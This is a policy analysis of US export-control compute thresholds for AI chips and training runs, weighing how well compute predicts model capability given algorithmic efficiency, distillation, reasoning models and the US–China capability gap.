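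Scheduled reviews are a reasonable middle course. The Diffusion Rule called for an annual review involving the departments of State, Energy and Defense. California's legislature kept the power to change its threshold but ordered a state agency to recommend changes annually from 2027. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. The remote access rule has no review date, so its threshold will stay the same until the government decides to revisit it. The comments due in January may be the only scheduled occasion when BIS has to consider whether 12 million is right.

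### One number or several

A single number is easy to apply. An operator can check whether it is under a limit of 12 million TPP by adding up the TPP of the chips in its inventory. But a single number also encourages companies to stay just below it, and it ignores whatever it does not measure. Adding a second number helps only if the rule-writer combines the two correctly. In 2022 a chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so designers could avoid the requirement by reducing either one. In 2023 BIS made reaching any one limit sufficient, so designers had to stay below all of them. The H20 did so, but it gave up most of its arithmetic speed.

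For data centers, networking speed could serve as a second measure to separate training from other work. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report a cluster only if it combined 10^20 operations per second with fast networking between the machines. BIS could apply the 12 million TPP limit to connected clusters suited to training, and a higher limit to chips without such links. This would have the same drawback as the 2022 controls, because an operator could rent out slower connections to avoid the lower limit and the customer could still run a large inference service.

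Setting several thresholds on the same scale avoids that problem. Under the Diffusion Rule's low-volume allowance, a seller had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, and needed a license only when the buyer's yearly total passed 26.9 million. The remote access rule goes directly from no duty under § 744.24 to a full license requirement. A reporting step at 3 million TPP would apply to more operators, but they would only have to file a form. BIS would learn how many data centers rent out 11 or 11.9 million TPP to Chinese companies, and whether those rentals go to the same few customers.

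## Judging whether compute is a good stand-in for capability

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that more computing power means more capable AI. Officials use that assumption in two ways. They count the operations used to train a model to decide whether it needs a closer look, and they limit chip sales because they believe a rival with fewer chips will have weaker models. Compute could be a good enough measure for one of these purposes but not the other.

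### The case for counting training operations

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute, and noted that developers set a compute budget before they start training. According to BIS, there is general agreement that more compute gives a better model "given a fixed model architecture". That condition weakens the argument, because rival developers use different designs. BIS acknowledged elsewhere in the rule that developers of closed models had private methods that got more capability from the same compute. It promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

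Heim and Koessler (2024), then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made a fuller case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. A developer can work out a run's compute before training begins, so a regulator can ask for precautions during the run, such as protecting the weights from theft. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or design. The cost of a run rises with its compute, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, at an optimistic rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour.

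They also argue that compute is a hard measure to cheat. A developer that cuts its compute to stay under a threshold ends up with a weaker model, while one facing a limit on test scores may be able to lower its score without weakening the model much.

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because each link between the two is loose. More compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean more capability, and more capability usually means more risk.

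### How well compute predicts test scores

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score a developer can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. It uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, a curve shows the score that only 2 percent of models with a given amount of compute exceed. At 10^24 operations, that score is 83 percent for following instructions, 54 percent on hard competition mathematics and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions.

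The researchers fitted curves to older open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and checked them against models released in the following months. On four of the tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

This supports using compute as a filter well, because an official mainly wants to know how capable a model below the threshold could be. But knowing the compute improved predictions less than the curves suggest. For newer models, a flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve. Many models also scored far below their curve, so compute is a better guide to what a developer could achieve than to what it did achieve.

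Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among models that one developer trained in the same way, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute:

score = 0.168 × ln(training operations) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the developer's methods and data. Ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 points. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, so a tenfold increase in compute equals a little over eight months of progress. The slope of 0.168 comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Across that range, a tenfold increase equals six to ten months of progress.

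Better methods accounted for about 0.30 of the 0.55 points, and more compute accounted for most of the rest. A count of operations therefore leaves out roughly half of what made the best models better.

### Algorithms that need less compute

On these figures, the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.30 ÷ 0.168)). Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a factor of 50.

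Other estimates are just as uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of three- to fourfold progress a year, but one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures something different because it concerns running models. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, about 60-fold, is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a research institute that favors strict limits on AI.

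The table applies each rate for two years to a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025, when BIS published its threshold.

| Yearly factor | Operations for the same capability in January 2027 | Time on 12 million TPP at 40 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 14 months |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 months |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 39 days |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1 day |

The last row is probably far off. MIRI's method measures how soon a model trained with less compute matches one trained with more. According to a reply on the forum LessWrong, the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much compute for what they could do that their successors could match them with far less. Even at a factor of six, though, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss a new model as capable as the ones BIS had in mind.

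If the trend continues, training compute will eventually become useless as a control point. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An RTX 4090 does about 4 × 10^21 operations in a year at 40 percent utilization. A training requirement of 10^26 operations in 2025 would fall to that level in about four and a half years if it shrank tenfold a year, or about nine years if it shrank threefold. This extrapolation is unreliable, and the card's small memory would be another obstacle.

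The cause of the efficiency gains matters for chip controls. Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms explain them all. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, training DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than training GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain came from better training data, and that some methods help more in larger runs. In one experiment it describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

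If this holds at larger scales, a company with few chips gains less from a published method than a company with many does. Chip controls would then keep working even though ideas spread freely. The evidence is thin, because the experiment stopped at 10^18 operations, and today's large runs use more than a million times as many.

Heim and Koessler respond to the whole objection by arguing that efficiency improves gradually and for everyone, so regulators can adjust the threshold. They add that a developer can't choose to be more efficient just to avoid a rule. Their answer is persuasive if someone adjusts the threshold, but the remote access rule sets no date for doing so.

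### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports what happened when DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Science questions (GPQA) |
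|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, middle | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this. Training the largest of the small models on them takes

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^9 ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

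One H100 could do that in a little over three weeks at 40 percent utilization. Alibaba had already done most of the small model's training, and DeepSeek had trained R1, but a count of the final step's compute includes neither.

The Diffusion Rule's definition would probably have missed much of the compute too. It counted later training, including fine-tuning, but left out the "collection and curation" of training data, which arguably includes generating answers with a stronger model. The European guidelines also leave out the compute used to train the stronger model.

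Epoch AI found that distillation saves a very large amount of compute on single tests, but estimates that across a broad range of abilities it cuts the compute needed several-fold, probably less than tenfold. Distilled models are weaker at recalling facts, and developers may have tuned them to do well on particular tests. Developers also still have to do their own reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning skills.

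Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, because a developer needs only an account with the stronger model's provider. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on its Claude model's outputs. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in the R1 example. Providers can watch for mass copying or limit their best models to selected customers.

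### Thinking longer, and newer models with less training

A reasoning model does better on hard problems partly because it computes more when it answers. None of that appears in its training total.

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 reportedly share a base model with GPT-4o, which makes the three a useful comparison. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 at its high setting 2.28. To get the same gain from training compute alone, OpenAI would have needed

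e^(0.51 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 21 times as many operations

The lowest and highest slopes give a range of 13 to 70 times. The gain comes from both extra training in reasoning and longer thinking, and the tests lean toward mathematics and reasoning, where such models do best. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer.

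Models can therefore rank differently by compute than by capability. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scores higher, 2.65 to 2.09.

Grok 4 had the largest training run on Epoch AI's list, but its score of 2.51 is the same as o3's. Several leading models, including o3, took less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold a year.

Another example came in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said that every improvement in GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2 came from post-training on the same base model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually took about 1 percent as much. Under that rule, the two models would have the same compute count.

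Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that post-training compute could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year, and that developers would then have to make whole training runs bigger again. OpenAI's later pre-training improvements fit that forecast, though they don't show how much compute OpenAI used.

*Beyond Training* (2026) goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is fair if the claim is that compute alone determines capability. The paper would still keep training thresholds as a first screen and add rules on the compute used at run time. A limit on chips also restricts longer thinking, because that thinking has to run on chips. The paper's objection weakens the case for the 10^26 threshold far more than the case for the 12 million one.

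### Capability is not risk

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. She called the relationship between compute and risk uncertain and fast-changing. Heim and Koessler answer that she misunderstands the purpose of the thresholds. They want to use compute only to pick out which models to test, and to base later decisions on the test results. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a full risk assessment.

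The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both expect a threshold to make mistakes, and those mistakes matter less when crossing it triggers only tests and reports. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not set the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. The Diffusion Rule came close to using compute that way, because it applied a presumption of denial to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Hooker's objection applied to that rule almost in full.

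Capable models that fall below the threshold are a harder problem for a filter. DeepSeek V4-Pro may be one. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier, its pre-training compute was below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. The UK's AI Security Institute tested V4-Pro's hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found them similar to those of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. A lower threshold would catch such a model but also many harmless ones.

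### How far Chinese models trail

Most measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare open-weight models with closed American ones. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so the results are a fair guide to how China is doing, though they leave out closed Chinese models.

| Measured by | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Combined test scores | 4 months on average |
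| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, mid-2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The two Epoch AI figures come from its *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which had come out half a year earlier, in December 2025. In its full assessment, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

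The trend is unclear. Epoch AI estimated the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026, but AISI found the lag in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

A single model release can quickly change how far behind China appears to be. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Not all of those benchmarks tested hacking, so the release doesn't prove Amodei wrong. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, says in *Kimi K3* that Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources".

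Public benchmarks may understate how far followers trail the leader. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. "Months behind" usually means how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's current position.

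### What the gap says about chip controls

Chinese developers have much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu together. The results of Ho and colleagues give a rough idea of how far behind this should leave a company with equally good methods:

lag in years ≈ 0.168 × ln(ratio of compute) ÷ 0.55

| Leader's compute compared with the follower's | Expected lag |
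|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 months |
| 3 times | 4 months |
| 5 times | 6 months |
| 10 times | 8.4 months |

If distillation makes up for a factor of three, a tenfold compute shortage shrinks to about 3.3-fold and the expected lag falls to a little over four months, close to the measured gap. This match gives some support to the idea that compute matters, but it relies on spending by a few companies and a slope from a few older models. It also doesn't show why the Chinese companies had less compute.

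Chinese AI companies might have been short of compute even without export controls. Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (Wu and Ho, 2026) puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Companies with less revenue usually buy fewer chips, but a shortage of chips also limits revenue, because a company with fewer chips can't serve as many paying customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects economics to decide the long-run gap more than ability.

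Nobody has measured how much compute Chinese developers would have had with free access to American chips. If they would have had twice as much as they have now, the controls account for about two and a half months of the gap. With five times as much, the controls would account for about six months, or nearly all of it. Other influences on the gap, such as talent, could also change these estimates.

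Successful Chinese models are weak evidence that compute is a poor stand-in for capability. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China under the 2022 rule, so V3's strength is little help in judging how DeepSeek would have done under the stricter limits of 2023. Smuggled and rented chips make the comparison even harder.

Chinese developers' own statements are limited evidence of whether compute is a good stand-in for capability. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI describes as the chief executive of Zhipu, said that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening". Epoch AI connects this with export controls and China's weaker domestic chips, but Tang mentions neither in the quoted remark. The head of a company that competes for chips and investment may also have reasons to stress how hard its position is.

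The effect of the controls may grow. American companies are building data centers with millions of chips, and Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Leading companies can also use more copies of their best models to speed up their research, so the gap in capability could widen even if the ratio of compute stays the same.

A delay of four to seven months still allows dangerous skills to spread. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. The controls have failed if their purpose is to keep such a skill from rivals altogether, but the delay may still be very useful if the purpose is to give defenders time to prepare, provided they use it.

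### Counting the chips a company can run

Once anyone can download a capable model, a government can no longer control who has it, but it can still influence how many copies someone runs. A company with 757 H100s, just under the remote access limit, could run coding agents for between 900 and 23,000 engineers, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a software company. A count of training operations would miss this use because the company would not have trained a model.

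Installed capacity, the total speed of the chips a company can use, covers this work as well as experiments, reinforcement learning and distillation. Measuring it doesn't require deciding which operations belong to which model.

Some proposals for international AI agreements already limit computing speed as well as total training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares their thresholds. The H100 equivalents below assume 16-bit numbers.

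| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher | 16 H100s | No speed limit given |
| Miotti | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000) |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000) |

The 12 million limit, at 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, falls between the last two proposals' lower thresholds. A limit aimed at agents should apply to a customer's combined chips across all data centers, because a company can spread its agents across unconnected ones. To add up those chips, BIS would need reports from every operator, and customers would have to use their real names.

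Capacity is an imperfect measure too, because it leaves out memory and because a fixed TPP limit allows more work each year as models need less compute to run. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three a year, as *The Price of Progress* estimates, 12 million TPP would do as much in three years as 324 million TPP does today.

More agents do not always get more done, either. The difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of AI researchers, according to a July 2026 report on Epoch AI's software-progress page. Capacity is most informative when tasks are easy to split, as when a company searches thousands of programs for security holes. Model quality matters more for a single hard problem.

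### Measures other than compute

**Capability tests** measure what officials care about, and CAISI and AISI have shown that governments can run them on foreign models soon after release. But a test of a new model comes too late to affect its training, and when chips are exported there may be no model to test yet. Tests also become outdated quickly, and a model can score well below what it will achieve after post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can have the same effect on capability as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Tests are therefore better suited to deciding which finished models to control. The Diffusion Rule moved toward this by exempting closed models no better than the best published one, though its test, "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", left developers some room to choose the benchmarks.

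**Effective compute** multiplies the number of operations by an estimate of how efficient the developer's methods are. In principle, this removes the largest objection to counting operations. But if methods improve by a factor of 2 to 50 a year, the correction after two years could be from 4 to 2,500, a range too wide for any company to tell whether it had crossed a legal threshold.

**Company spending** combines the cost of training, experiments and running models in one number that accountants already track. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A developer could not easily avoid a spending threshold by moving work from training to post-training, and small companies would fall below it. Spending works less well as a measure for export controls, because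 BIS cannot audit a private company in Shenzhen, and a group like Alibaba buys chips for shops and cloud customers as well as for its own models. Controls also raise black-market chip prices, so a company buying smuggled chips could spend more and get less compute.

**End-use rules** depend on what the buyer will do with the chips. They can cover a small but important project, such as a weapons laboratory with 50 chips, that no sensible compute threshold would catch. But BIS has to find out about the project first, which is hard in China because of military-civil fusion. End use is more reliable as a reason to allow an export, since the customer then has a motive to provide evidence. The exemption for recommender systems works this way. BIS could offer similar terms for other work that is easy to verify, such as a weather service that runs one published program on a fixed schedule, and keep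 the compute test for everyone else.
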